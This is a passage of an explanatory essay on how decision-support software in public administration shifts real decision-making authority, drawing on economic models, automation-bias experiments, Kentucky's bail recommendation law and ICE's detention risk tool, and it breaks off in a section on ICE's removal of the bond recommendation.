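# Decision-support AI in public administration and who holds decision-making authority

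## What it means for authority to move when software recommends

Decision-support software in public administration, also called a recommendation system, scores, ranks or flags cases, or proposes an action. It leaves the legal power to decide with an official, usually the one who reads its output. Customs services use such software to choose which cargo to inspect, police forces to rank alerts, and welfare offices to sort claims. Economists, lawyers and scholars of public administration have long argued over how much the official's power matters once officials see the software's output, and over who gains if it matters less than before.

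Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and detains non-citizens in the United States, has relied since 2012 on an automated tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whom to detain and whom to release (Evans and Koulish, 2020, *Manipulating Risk*). An officer takes a newly detained person through dozens of questions, which can last half an hour or more, according to the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. The officer can then accept or override the tool's recommendation, so a human formally makes the decision.

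That formality is poor evidence of who actually made the decision. The officer may have weighed the person's record and family ties and reached the same view as the tool, or may have clicked "detain" because it was the quickest option and twenty people were waiting outside.

### The chain of delegation and the official at its end

The officer is at the end of a long chain of delegation. Voters elect a legislature, the legislature passes statutes, a minister (in the United States, a cabinet secretary serving an elected president) answers for a department, an agency turns the statutes into instructions, and the officer applies the instructions to a person. Those who delegate a task keep some means of checking how others carry it out. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, the Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002) list the main ones in continental Europe: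 administrative acts must rest on law, superiors countersign or review non-routine decisions, and citizens can appeal to a court.

None of these checks removes discretion, the room an official has to choose between lawful courses of action. The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic explanation in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He studied police officers, teachers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, and argued that their routines and shortcuts in effect become the policy that the public meets. Much of their work, he wrote, is too complicated to reduce to a programme; nobody can give a police officer instructions for every hostile encounter. Society also wants officials to respond to each person's circumstances, with compassion where the case calls for it. Discretion also maintains workers' self-regard and persuades clients that their well-being depends on the worker,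 which gives the welfare state some of its legitimacy. More rules do not necessarily reduce discretion, because when regulations are encyclopaedic and constantly changing, officials can enforce them only selectively, and they choose which ones to enforce.

Lipsky's account of the Boston Housing Authority shows how hard it is to remove staff discretion with a written rule. In 1968, under federal pressure to integrate its housing projects, the authority adopted a rule that staff could offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios. Applicants who refused all the offers went back to the bottom of the list. Many employees disliked the rule, and it failed. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, interpreted the exceptions generously, and mislaid files, so that anyone who could find an applicant's file could help that applicant. Managers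 of individual projects did not report vacancies, or showed unwelcome applicants only the worst flats.

The staff got around the rule because they handled the files and the information. A program that allocates flats from a central list would block several of these workarounds, though a manager could still fail to report a vacancy. This is one reason software can shift authority where a circular from headquarters could not. The Boston case also shows that elected politicians did not fully control outcomes before the software came. A tool that narrows an official's discretion may therefore bring decisions closer to what the legislature voted for, or take them further away. In Boston, narrower discretion would have helped integration.

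### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models the difference between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds that right. In the model, a superior has formal authority, and a subordinate investigates possible projects and proposes one. The superior learns which projects are good with probability E, and doing so takes time and effort. The subordinate learns this with probability e.

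A superior who knows the facts picks the project she likes best, whatever her subordinate proposes. If she does not know them but the subordinate does, she approves the proposal, because it is on average better than nothing and a blind choice could turn out much worse. If neither knows them, no project goes ahead. The subordinate's proposal therefore determines the outcome with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the superior knows the facts and e is the probability that the subordinate does.

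In the detention office, the officer has the role of the superior, because the officer holds the right to decide, and the software is the adviser. Suppose the software is right about the facts with probability e = 0.8. We can then compare an officer who has time to look into nearly every case with one who does not.

| | Light caseload (E = 0.9) | Heavy caseload (E = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer decides on own knowledge | 0.90 | 0.20 |
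| Adviser's proposal prevails | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Neither knows | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The law is the same in both columns. The adviser has become no better. Yet its proposals now settle eight times as many cases.

E can fall so far because, in the model, the superior checks only until the burden of a little more checking equals its benefit, which is proportional to 1 − αe. Here α is congruence, the fraction of her best possible result that the superior gets when the adviser's favourite project goes ahead. When the adviser is competent and like-minded, αe is close to 1 and she gains little by checking. A larger caseload adds to the burden because all the cases draw on the same attention. If the burden rises with the square of her total effort, E is inversely proportional to the number of cases, so a caseload four and a half times as large lowers it from 0.9 to 0.2. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior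 with a short deadline also investigates less, and that she does not investigate at all if she trusts the adviser enough.

On this account, approving without checking is a sensible use of scarce time, not necessarily a sign of laziness. This fits what Lipsky saw before workers had software to defer to. His publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, lists "rubberstamping" applications among the practices that overburdened workers fall back on.

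Two features of the model fit public decisions poorly. Doing nothing is a harmless option in it, whereas a person in custody will be either held or freed. And the ignorant superior approves everything only because no serious proposal can leave her worse off than inaction. Aghion and Tirole note that if some proposals would harm her, and the adviser can show evidence that she can verify, she can withhold approval until that evidence rules out the bad project. Formal authority is then useful even to an official who knows nothing, because she can use it to obtain reasons. It is of little use for this when the adviser supplies a score and no reasons.

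### An adviser with no aims of its own

The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model has personal interests, such as an easier job, a better career or a pet project, but software has none. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to account for this difference. In this version, an agency has both a human official and an AI system. The official must still make an effort to learn anything. The software needs no effort, and with probability q it finds and reports the option the agency prefers.

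The official's effort falls as q rises, even when the official has the final say, because the official can rely on good software instead. It falls further the more the official shares the agency's preferences. With a simple quadratic cost of effort, the official learns the facts with probability 1 − βq, where β is the share of the official's own satisfaction that remains when the agency's favourite option is chosen. If q = 0.8, an official who keeps half the satisfaction (β = 0.5) learns the facts 60 percent of the time. One who shares the agency's aims completely (β = 1) learns them only 20 percent of the time, even without being overworked, which is as low as the detention officer's rate under a heavy caseload.

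Better software can then make outcomes worse. If aims coincide fully, the agency in this example gets its preferred outcome every time with no software, three times in four with software that is right half the time, and every time again with perfect software. The exact figures depend on the convenient cost function, and the decline disappears if officials' effort responds only weakly to the tool's quality. Athey and colleagues conclude that an agency may do well to keep a tool less reliable than is technically possible, or even to bias it against what its officials like, so that they keep working.

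The software in the model also makes no recommendation when it cannot determine the right answer. ICE's tool was at first somewhat similar, making no recommendation in nearly 20 percent of cases during its first year, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. A tool that returns an answer for every case doesn't give officials this signal to think a case through themselves.

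The larger change is that software, unlike a human adviser, cannot hold authority itself. An adviser whose proposals prevail has real authority and can use it for private ends, but when a program's proposals prevail, real authority belongs to whoever determined what it would propose. Athey and colleagues take this to be the agency, which gains more control over its staff. They also concede that somebody has to define the agency's objectives and put them into digital form, and that this is difficult.

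### Designers, and the others who could gain

In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis argued that in large agencies that decide thousands of routine cases, discretion passes from frontline officials to the software designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who design the systems. These people choose definitions, give vague terms a fixed meaning and decide how one database feeds another. Each choice then applies to every case. They called the result a system-level bureaucracy.

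Their main example is the Dutch system of student grants. At first, officials had enormous latitude. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford to study. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, initially to store data and print letters. But automating one step forced it to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s an official could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. Officials still formally assessed applications, but in practice "they merely pressed a button". A 1986 statute set out the assessment in detail, and from then on the computer issued decisions without an official's involvement unless a student objected.

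Decision support in the strict sense existed only in the middle period, when officials pressed the button. Before that, officials made the decisions themselves, and afterwards they no longer made them even formally. Bovens and Zouridis describe this as a gradual change that happened without explicit debate about whether it was desirable. They limit their claim to agencies with many similar cases, central management and if-then laws, and they left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Detention decisions, which involve judgements about danger and flight, fall somewhere between student grants and police patrols.

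Later writers have extended the thesis to newer technology. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) apply it to organisations that use data science, and Young, Bullock and Lecy, in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, argue that advances in AI are speeding up the shift of discretion away from frontline officials. An opposing school argues that better information expands what officials can do. Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, take a third position, that AI redistributes discretion among levels of an organisation, with routine matters going to the system and harder ones staying with people. Empirical tests of the thesis have given mixed results, but all three positions raise the same practical problem of finding out where discretion now lies.

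Authority can move to the organisations that employ designers as well as to the designers themselves. Agency headquarters can gain it most directly, by setting the threshold, the score at which a tool changes its recommendation. This can alter thousands of decisions without headquarters having to persuade any officers. Central government gains authority if it requires local offices to use one national tool, or links systems so that a definition written for one purpose governs another. Bovens and Zouridis give the example of linking the tax authority's records to those of the grants office, where efficiency requires a common definition of income and choosing that definition is a political act. Designers hold real authority to the extent that nobody above them understands or reviews their choices, though a court may still reject those choices. When the Dutch designers turned the rules on student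 travel expenses into an algorithm, an administrative court refused to accept their interpretation. Suppliers, the outside firms that build or run a system under contract, can also gain authority because they may be the only ones able to alter the system.

These possibilities have very different consequences for democracy. If a minister sets the threshold and answers to parliament for it, elected government has taken control from frontline officers. If a contractor set it years ago and nobody has reviewed it since, both the minister and the officer have lost control, and it is not obvious that the contractor has gained any, since it may have had no view on the matter.

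### Agreement and influence

The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the official's decision matches the recommendation, is the easiest thing to measure. According to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom its tool had recommended detaining. Decisions therefore matched a "detain" recommendation about 96.5 percent of the time. This figure doesn't show that the tool decides, because it would be the same if officers had studied every file and had their own reasons for detaining nearly all of these people.

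Whether authority has moved depends on the tool's influence, meaning the share of decisions that would have been different if its recommendation had been different or absent. The rate at which officials agree with the tool does not measure this. For example, two offices might each match the tool in 95 of 100 cases, when officials deciding alone would have matched it in 94 cases in the first office and 60 in the second. If every case has only two possible outcomes and nobody reacts against the tool, it changed one decision in the first office and 35 in the second. If some officials react by doing the opposite of what the tool recommends, it could have changed from 1 to 11 decisions in the first office and from 35 to 45 in the second.

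The rate at which an officer agrees with an adviser can hide a large change in how often the officer examines proposals. In the simplest version of Aghion and Tirole's model, with two projects worth considering, α is the probability that superior and adviser favour the same one. If α is 0.9, and we count only cases where the adviser makes a proposal, an officer who investigates nine cases in ten and accepts the proposal in the rest agrees with the adviser 91 percent of the time. If the officer investigates only two in ten, agreement rises to 98 percent, while the share of proposals accepted unexamined rises from 10 percent to 80.

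Officials can also agree with software more often because the software has been changed to match their decisions. Vice reported that officers overrode nearly 22 percent of the ICE tool's decisions in its first year, and that changes to the algorithm in 2014 reduced this to 7.6 percent. Perhaps officers became more deferential, or perhaps ICE brought the tool closer to what they were already doing, in which case the officers, if anything, had authority over the software. Aghion and Tirole saw the same difficulty in counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, because subordinates do not propose what they expect their superiors to reject.

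To measure influence, someone has to compare decisions with and without the recommendation, or before and after it changes. The two comparisons can give different answers, because officials who hardly need the tool, like those in the first office, might still follow it if its recommendations changed. In 2017, ICE removed "release" from the recommendations its tool could make. *Risk Assessment as Policy* compares decisions before and after the change, and found that a non-citizen's chance of release fell from about 10 percent to about 5 percent, while officers overrode "detain" only slightly more often. ICE also made the tool refer fewer cases to supervisors at the same time, so the drop reflects both changes, but it is still far better evidence of influence than any agreement rate.

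Who holds authority when software recommends depends on whether the outcome would change if the recommendation changed, and on who can change the recommendation. If the outcome would stay the same, officials have kept real authority, however often their decisions match the tool's recommendations. If it would change, real authority lies with the people who can alter the tool, who sometimes include frontline staff. Goldsmith and Yang describe a Spanish early-warning system for irregularities in public procurement whose users may override its alerts and also help IT staff refine its risk indicators. ICE's officers could also override their tool, but the agency rewrote it, and counting overrides cannot show whether the agency did so on its own initiative or because an elected president wanted it to.

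## How a recommendation changes an individual official's decision

A software recommendation can change an official's decision in three ways. It can give the official new information about the case. It can replace checks the official would otherwise have made. It can also make one option safer for the official's career, because an official who followed the recommendation can cite it in their defense if the case goes wrong.

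A recommendation can inform officials, replace their own checking, or let them share the blame. All three raise the agreement rate, but they affect authority differently. A caseworker who learns from a program that a client's income is exempt, and then looks up the rule, has still made the decision, but one who no longer looks up rules has left it to whoever wrote the program. A judge who releases a defendant because the legislature recommends it may know no more than before and have thought just as hard, but can now share the blame.

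### Advice as information

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on food assistance in California that measured how much advice changes the answers of people who know a subject fairly well. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps, while government staff decide the claims. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions on topics where government staff often make errors. Thirty-one worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot beside each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 percent.

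Caseworkers answered 49 percent of the questions correctly without help, 57 percent with a chatbot that was 53 to 73 percent accurate, and 76 percent with one that was at least 96 percent accurate. The advice improved their answers, but they did not simply copy it. On the hardest questions, caseworkers working alone scored 22 percent. Those whose chatbot was always correct scored 65 percent, although copying every suggestion would have given them 100 percent.

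On the questions that unaided caseworkers answered best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Careful people would make some of these mistakes too, so the drop alone doesn't show that the caseworkers had stopped thinking. Suppose a caseworker is right three times in four on yes-or-no questions and correctly believes that the chatbot is right nine times in ten. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 30 percent of questions, and the chatbot will be right in three-quarters of those disagreements. The caseworker will therefore get more answers right by deferring, even though this means giving up a correct answer in the other quarter.

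The experiment cannot show whether a chatbot stops caseworkers from looking things up, because the researchers asked everyone to work without search engines or other tools. Also, no client lost benefits because of a wrong answer. In ordinary work, caseworkers can also stop using a chatbot, and *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation of one that included a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, found that use tended to decline.

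### Advice in place of checking

Automation bias means following a system's output despite contrary evidence that the official has seen or could have checked. The International AI Safety Report (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result. Some errors come from acting on bad advice and others from failing to act because the system raised no alert. Earlier research found more of these errors when a tool was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. One would expect this from Athey and colleagues' model, since a good tool gives officials less reason to check.

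Most evidence on how a recommendation changes an individual's decision comes from aviation and medicine. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for automation bias in public administration with three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants assessed schoolteachers with the help of a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence they had. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

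People did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert in any of the three. This is good evidence against the idea that officials find a computer's advice uniquely hard to resist. It is weaker evidence against automation bias as defined above, because people might give way too easily to both advisers, and we cannot learn from comparing the two how far either one moved people from what they would have decided alone. A survey also lacks the conditions that would make an official stop checking, such as a queue of cases and months of experience with a tool that is usually right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials might become more deferential as they get used to such systems.

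The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for this tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The effect was no stronger for the algorithm than for the human expert.

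Selective adherence matters because it can lead to unequal treatment even when the tool is accurate and even-handed. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 10 people in each of two groups, and officials act on 80 percent of the flags in one group and 50 percent in the other. The error then harms eight people in the first group and five in the second, although the software treated both groups alike. An audit of the software alone would not reveal this disparity. Officials in such an office have kept much of their authority but are using it badly, with the tool's output as support.

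The civil servants in the third experiment showed no selective adherence. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the participants may also have been less prone to the bias all along, or more careful in answering a survey on ethnicity. Separating these explanations would require a comparable group of civil servants tested before the scandal.

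A newer experiment suggests that training could also matter. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave a target-identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The cadets made an identification, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task earlier. The cadets' courses cover working with AI, and they expect to use such systems in combat. But the researchers say they cannot prove the training made the difference, because they could not assign people to West Point at random.

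The cadet experiment asked for a judgement before and after the advice, which measures influence directly, unlike the Dutch comparison between advisers. But this meant that participants had already studied the problem when the advice arrived, which removes most of the risk that they would read the recommendation first and never form their own view. If that is the main danger for officials, the experiment may understate how much a recommendation influences them in an office where the score is at the top of the file.

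No serving official decided a real case in any of these experiments. The caseworkers advise applicants, the cadets are future officers, and the Dutch civil servants judged fictional teachers. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a newspaper could report the decision.

### A natural experiment in Kentucky

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant can leave jail before trial, and often requires money. In Kentucky, a court employee interviewed the defendant, calculated a risk score, and telephoned a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail. The judge decided in a few minutes. The score ran from 0 to 24 and came from a simple checklist, which added, for example, seven points for a new charge while another case was pending and two for a history of drug or alcohol abuse (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*).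 The judge heard only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

On 8 June 2011, a state law added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a reason over the phone, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

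*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) examines a Kentucky law that separated two things agencies usually introduce together, a prediction and a recommendation. A prediction estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be rearrested. A recommendation is advice on what to do about that risk, and someone has to choose the cut-off. Kentucky calculated the score in the same way before and after the law, so a judge who heard "moderate" about a defendant in May would have heard "moderate" about the same defendant in July, but with a recommendation attached. If a recommendation matters only because it conveys the prediction, the law should not have changed judges' decisions.

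The rate of lenient decisions, those that required no money, started at 31 percent among low- and moderate-risk defendants and rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. The data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The comparison could be misleading if something else in the law, which ran to about 150 pages, affected the two groups differently. Under one such provision, police were to issue citations for many minor offences instead of making arrests, and Albright leaves those offences out.

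Albright also looked more closely at defendants who were nearly the same, since a defendant with 13 points got the recommendation but one with 14 did not. Albright measured how much more often judges were lenient just below each boundary between risk levels than just above it, before and after the law.

| Boundary | Gap before the law (points) | Gap after the law (points) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
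| Between low and moderate (5 and 6) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Between moderate and high (13 and 14) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

A gap of 6.5 points already existed at the upper boundary before the law. Judges reacted to the word "high", and defendants just above the boundary were also more likely to have a felony conviction. Both were still true after the law, so subtracting the old gap from the new one removes their effects and leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

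The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which the officer and judge could leave out of their conversation before June 2011. Part of the 6.2 points could therefore come from judges who were hearing the level for the first time. The lower boundary shows how common that was, because the level changes there but the recommendation does not. The gap at that boundary before the law was about 80 percent of the gap after it, which implies that judges had already been using the level in roughly 80 percent of cases. New exposure to the level can then explain at most a fifth of the level's own effect at the upper boundary, which Albright calculates was no more than 8.1 points. A fifth of 8.1 is about 1.6, so the recommendation itself added between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

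Judges were lenient in 16 percent of cases with a score of 14, so an increase of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points means the recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common for defendants near the cut-off. Earlier versions of the paper gave higher figures, up to 50 percent. The range accounts for judges who had not been hearing the risk level, but not for sampling error, which could be considerable because the data include less than three months before the law took effect.

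Albright also examined people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could have learned little or nothing new about them from the label "low risk", yet the share of lenient decisions rose by 14 to 15 percentage points from 66 percent. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that the recommendation changed decisions by some means other than conveying the score.

The recommendation had a large effect on the Kentucky judges' decisions, but even after the law, they required money bail in about half of the cases where the recommendation was not to.

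### Does a recommendation give judges cover?

Albright argues that the recommendation made leniency less risky for the judge. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have done no harm. Once the law was in place, a judge could say that the legislature had recommended release, so "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature," as Albright told McKay.

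In a simplified form of Albright's model, a judge requires payment for release when pB is greater than dC. The chance that the defendant will reoffend or miss court if released without paying is p, and B is the blame the judge would then suffer. The chance that the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail is d, and C is how bad that outcome is for the judge. Suppose d is 0.5, C is 1 and B is 4. The judge then requires payment from anyone whose risk is above 12.5 percent. If a recommendation reduces B to 2.5, the threshold rises to 20 percent. Defendants whose risk is between 12.5 and 20 percent are now released without paying, even though the judge considers them as risky as before.

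Self-protection fits the Kentucky figures, but so do other explanations. Judges may have followed the law because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. Having to give a reason, even a short one, may have discouraged some from disagreeing. The recommendation may also have given judges information. A "moderate" rating shows how a defendant's risk compares with that of other defendants, not how likely the defendant is to reoffend, so judges might reasonably have inferred from the new law that moderate-risk defendants were safer than the word suggested. This last explanation is weaker for defendants with no record and a minor charge, whom judges presumably already thought safe.

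Court records do not measure blame, and Albright calls the direct evidence that it influences judges' decisions anecdotal. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. These examples make blame a believable explanation but do not show how many decisions it accounts for. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright more cautiously writes that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", without specifying that the cost is blame.

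A better test would keep the tool the same and vary how much a judge has to fear from a mistake. Elections come close to this, because many American judges must win votes to keep their jobs. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) compared bail judges who faced a competitive partisan election with colleagues who did not. Just before the vote, the judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Shortly afterwards, their decisions returned to normal.

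Information does not easily explain this, since a score is no more informative in October than in December. Displaced checking does not fit well either, unless campaigning left the judges with less time for their cases. Fear of blame accounts for both the rise and the return to normal. When a judge releases someone against a recommendation to detain, the recommendation is in effect a warning on the record that an opponent can find.

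But the result doesn't establish that the recommendation caused the extra detentions. Judges might become harsher towards dangerous-looking defendants before any election, and the algorithm recommends detaining many of the same people. Their decisions would then match the tool more often even if it had no more influence than before. Ruling this out would require comparing defendants just above and just below the tool's threshold in the weeks before a vote. If judges fear departing from the recommendation, detention should jump at the threshold by more than it does at other times. The study covers 38,953 cases and 55 judges, according to Angelova and colleagues' appendix, but only 17 of those judges were up for re-election, which is a small sample for estimating the effect of elections.

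The shares of defendants who reoffended or missed court barely changed, though one would expect them to fall if judges followed the tool more closely because it was right. This is a little surprising because *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90 percent of judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny, at least from competitive partisan elections, does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

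Some judges may also use a score to defend decisions they have already made. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, reports that judges facing heavy caseloads and public scrutiny selectively cited risk scores in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. A judge who would have detained the defendant anyway has lost no authority to the tool, though citing the score makes the decision harder to criticise. This practice cannot fully explain the Kentucky result, because the decisions themselves changed there.

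Judges also vary widely around the average. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15 percent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. Judges who departed from the tool often gave more weight than it did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. Half of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers knew about the judges. The tool's influence on a defendant's case may therefore depend heavily on which judge decides it.

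A change in bail decisions also does not necessarily reduce the number of people in jail. The American Constitution Society (2018) examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia that aimed to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and found little or no effect on incarceration rates. This is compatible with Albright's result, which concerns whether the judge's first bail decision required money. Some of the defendants who did not have to pay might otherwise have paid and gone home anyway.

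The authority that Kentucky's judges lost went to the legislature, which wanted fewer people in jail and so recommended leniency for risk scores below 14. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. With a cut-off of 2, the same risk scores would have led to recommendations of leniency for fewer people than judges were already treating leniently. An elected body set Kentucky's cut-off in a public statute, but one set by an agency or a contractor could offer an anxious judge much the same protection.

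## Defaults and the cost of disagreeing in immigration enforcement

Kentucky changed its judges' decisions through a public statute. An agency that runs its own software can influence its staff less visibly, because it controls what the program recommends and how much work it takes to reject a recommendation. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has revised its detention tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, many times since 2013, and twice it removed an option. In Britain, the Home Office has two immigration tools that make some recommendations easier to accept than to reject.

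### What the American tool asks and proposes

Immigration detention in the United States is a civil measure meant to ensure that people attend their hearings and to protect the public in the meantime. Congress requires ICE to detain some people, including those with certain convictions. For many others, the law lets ICE choose between detention, release on a bond of at least $1,500, and release on conditions, as Judge Alvin Hellerstein explained in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), a case about detention in New York. To be released, a person must satisfy an officer that they are not dangerous and are likely to appear at future hearings. ICE introduced the tool to guide this choice, testing it from July 2012 and using it nationwide from January 2013.

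The form has up to 178 data fields, according to the DHS inspector general's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015). *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes how the program uses the answers. An officer first records vulnerabilities, such as serious illness, pregnancy or sole responsibility for a child. The program then checks whether the law requires detention. Next it scores the person's danger to the public, largely from criminal records in an FBI database, and their risk of absconding. The absconding score at first depended on factors such as family ties, a stable address and length of residence.

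The program converts each of the two scores into a level (low, medium or high) and looks up the combination in a table. The original version gave one of four recommendations: detain without bond, detain unless the person pays a bond, release, or leave the decision to a supervisor. It recommended release for people with low risk on both scores. ICE could therefore change the outcome for thousands of people by editing the points for one factor, the severity rating of one crime, the cutoffs between levels, or the final table.

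Once the recommendation appears, the officer has to agree or disagree, and give reasons for disagreeing. A supervisor then reads the recommendation and the officer's comments and makes the final decision. The supervisor has usually not conducted the interview and knows the case mainly from the form.

### Why a small amount of paperwork can matter

According to Koulish and Calvo (2019) in *The Human Factor*, the Obama administration deliberately made disagreeing with the tool possible but slightly laborious. Its officials expected ICE officers to be harsher than the administration wanted, and hoped the tool would nudge them towards leniency. In the behavioural economics that inspired the tool, a nudge leaves every option open but makes one the easiest to take.

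Suppose officers handle 100 low-risk cases and must write a justification whenever they depart from the tool's proposal. In 30 cases they want detention strongly enough to write one, in 20 they want release that strongly, and in the other 50 they have a mild preference or none. If the tool proposes release, officers release 70 people. If it proposes detention, they release 20. The law and the officers' opinions are the same in both situations, so whoever chose the default decided the outcome of the other 50 cases.

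The middle group grows as refusal takes more work. There is evidence from policing, where software was not involved, that paperwork requirements change what officials do. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, cites a study of the New York City Police Department. After the department began requiring additional documentation for street stops, officers made fewer stops, and a larger share of their searches turned up contraband.

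Hausman found that while ICE's tool could still recommend release, officers overrode that recommendation well over half the time, but they virtually never overrode a recommendation to detain. They had to justify overrides in both directions, so the effort of writing a justification cannot explain why nearly all the overrides were toward detention. The officers, or the people they answered to, strongly preferred detention, and the nudge was too weak to change that.

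Unlike immigration officers, criminal court judges in some places override recommendations to detain more often than recommendations to release. In one study that Hausman cites, judges overrode 12 percent of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. Hausman knows of no setting besides immigration enforcement in which officials almost never override a tool's advice to detain.

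### How the officers changed the tool

Officers overrode the tool in 49,861 of 228,095 cases between 30 July 2012 and 31 December 2013, according to DHS OIG, an early override rate of nearly 22 percent. The 228,095 cases include 41,971 in which the tool made no recommendation and passed the case to a supervisor. If officers could override only actual recommendations, they rejected 26.8 percent of them.

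In its reply to the inspector general, ICE credited changes in the software for the later fall in the override rate to 7.6 percent. ICE had compared the tool's recommendations with its field offices' decisions for every category of crime and every flight-risk factor, then changed the scoring and decision logic in August 2013 and January 2014. It presented the lower override rate as a success, although it also told the inspector general that some overrides were desirable.

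One of the August changes made the tool produce an automatic decision to detain in expedited removal cases, a fast-track form of deportation. If ICE kept counting those cases in the total, they would have lowered the override rate without any officer changing their mind.

The inspector general was unimpressed with how ICE evaluated the tool. ICE had built it to change officers' decisions, but its measures concentrated on whether officers completed the assessment and whether the assessment matched decisions they would have made anyway. ICE did not track how many people absconded after the tool had recommended release, or how often immigration judges offered bond to people whom ICE had refused to release.

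Adjusting ICE's risk classification tool to match officers' decisions made it harsher. Koulish and Calvo studied 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, during which ICE used 19 versions of the algorithm, and found that officers objected more often to low-risk classifications than to high-risk ones. The easiest way to reduce objections was therefore to classify fewer people as low risk. Evans and Koulish, who obtained the scoring rules through a lawsuit, found that ICE did this by changing the points for some offences and the thresholds between levels, so that characteristics it had treated as low risk now counted as moderate. During the national launch, ICE had also told supervisors they could override the tool to follow existing local policy on detention and bond.

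In this period, field offices had considerable real authority over the software. Frontline staff could not edit the program, but their objections determined how headquarters edited it.

Changes to the software do not explain every change in the override rate. Koulish and Calvo found that officers' rate of disagreement fell from 30 percent to a little over 15 in the year after the 2012 presidential election, although the software version stayed the same. The rate rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 as the 2016 election approached. Koulish and Calvo attribute some of the variation to politics, noting that the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump in 2016. The mix of cases also affected how often officers disagreed, and a four-year dataset covers too few elections to separate their effect cleanly from that of other changes in the same months.

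### Removing bond

ICE had so far only adjusted who got which recommendation, but in February 2015 it removed one of the four, the recommendation of bond. In *Declaration of David Hausman*, Hausman (2020) compiled New York figures from ICE's records for the *Velesaca* lawsuit. The tool recommended bond in 1,947 of 9,248 New York cases (about 21 percent) up to 13 February 2015, and in none of the 11,185 cases after that date.

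Officers and supervisors still had the legal power to set a bond. In New York, they set 559 bonds in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016. They set four in 2017, so setting a bond was still possible.

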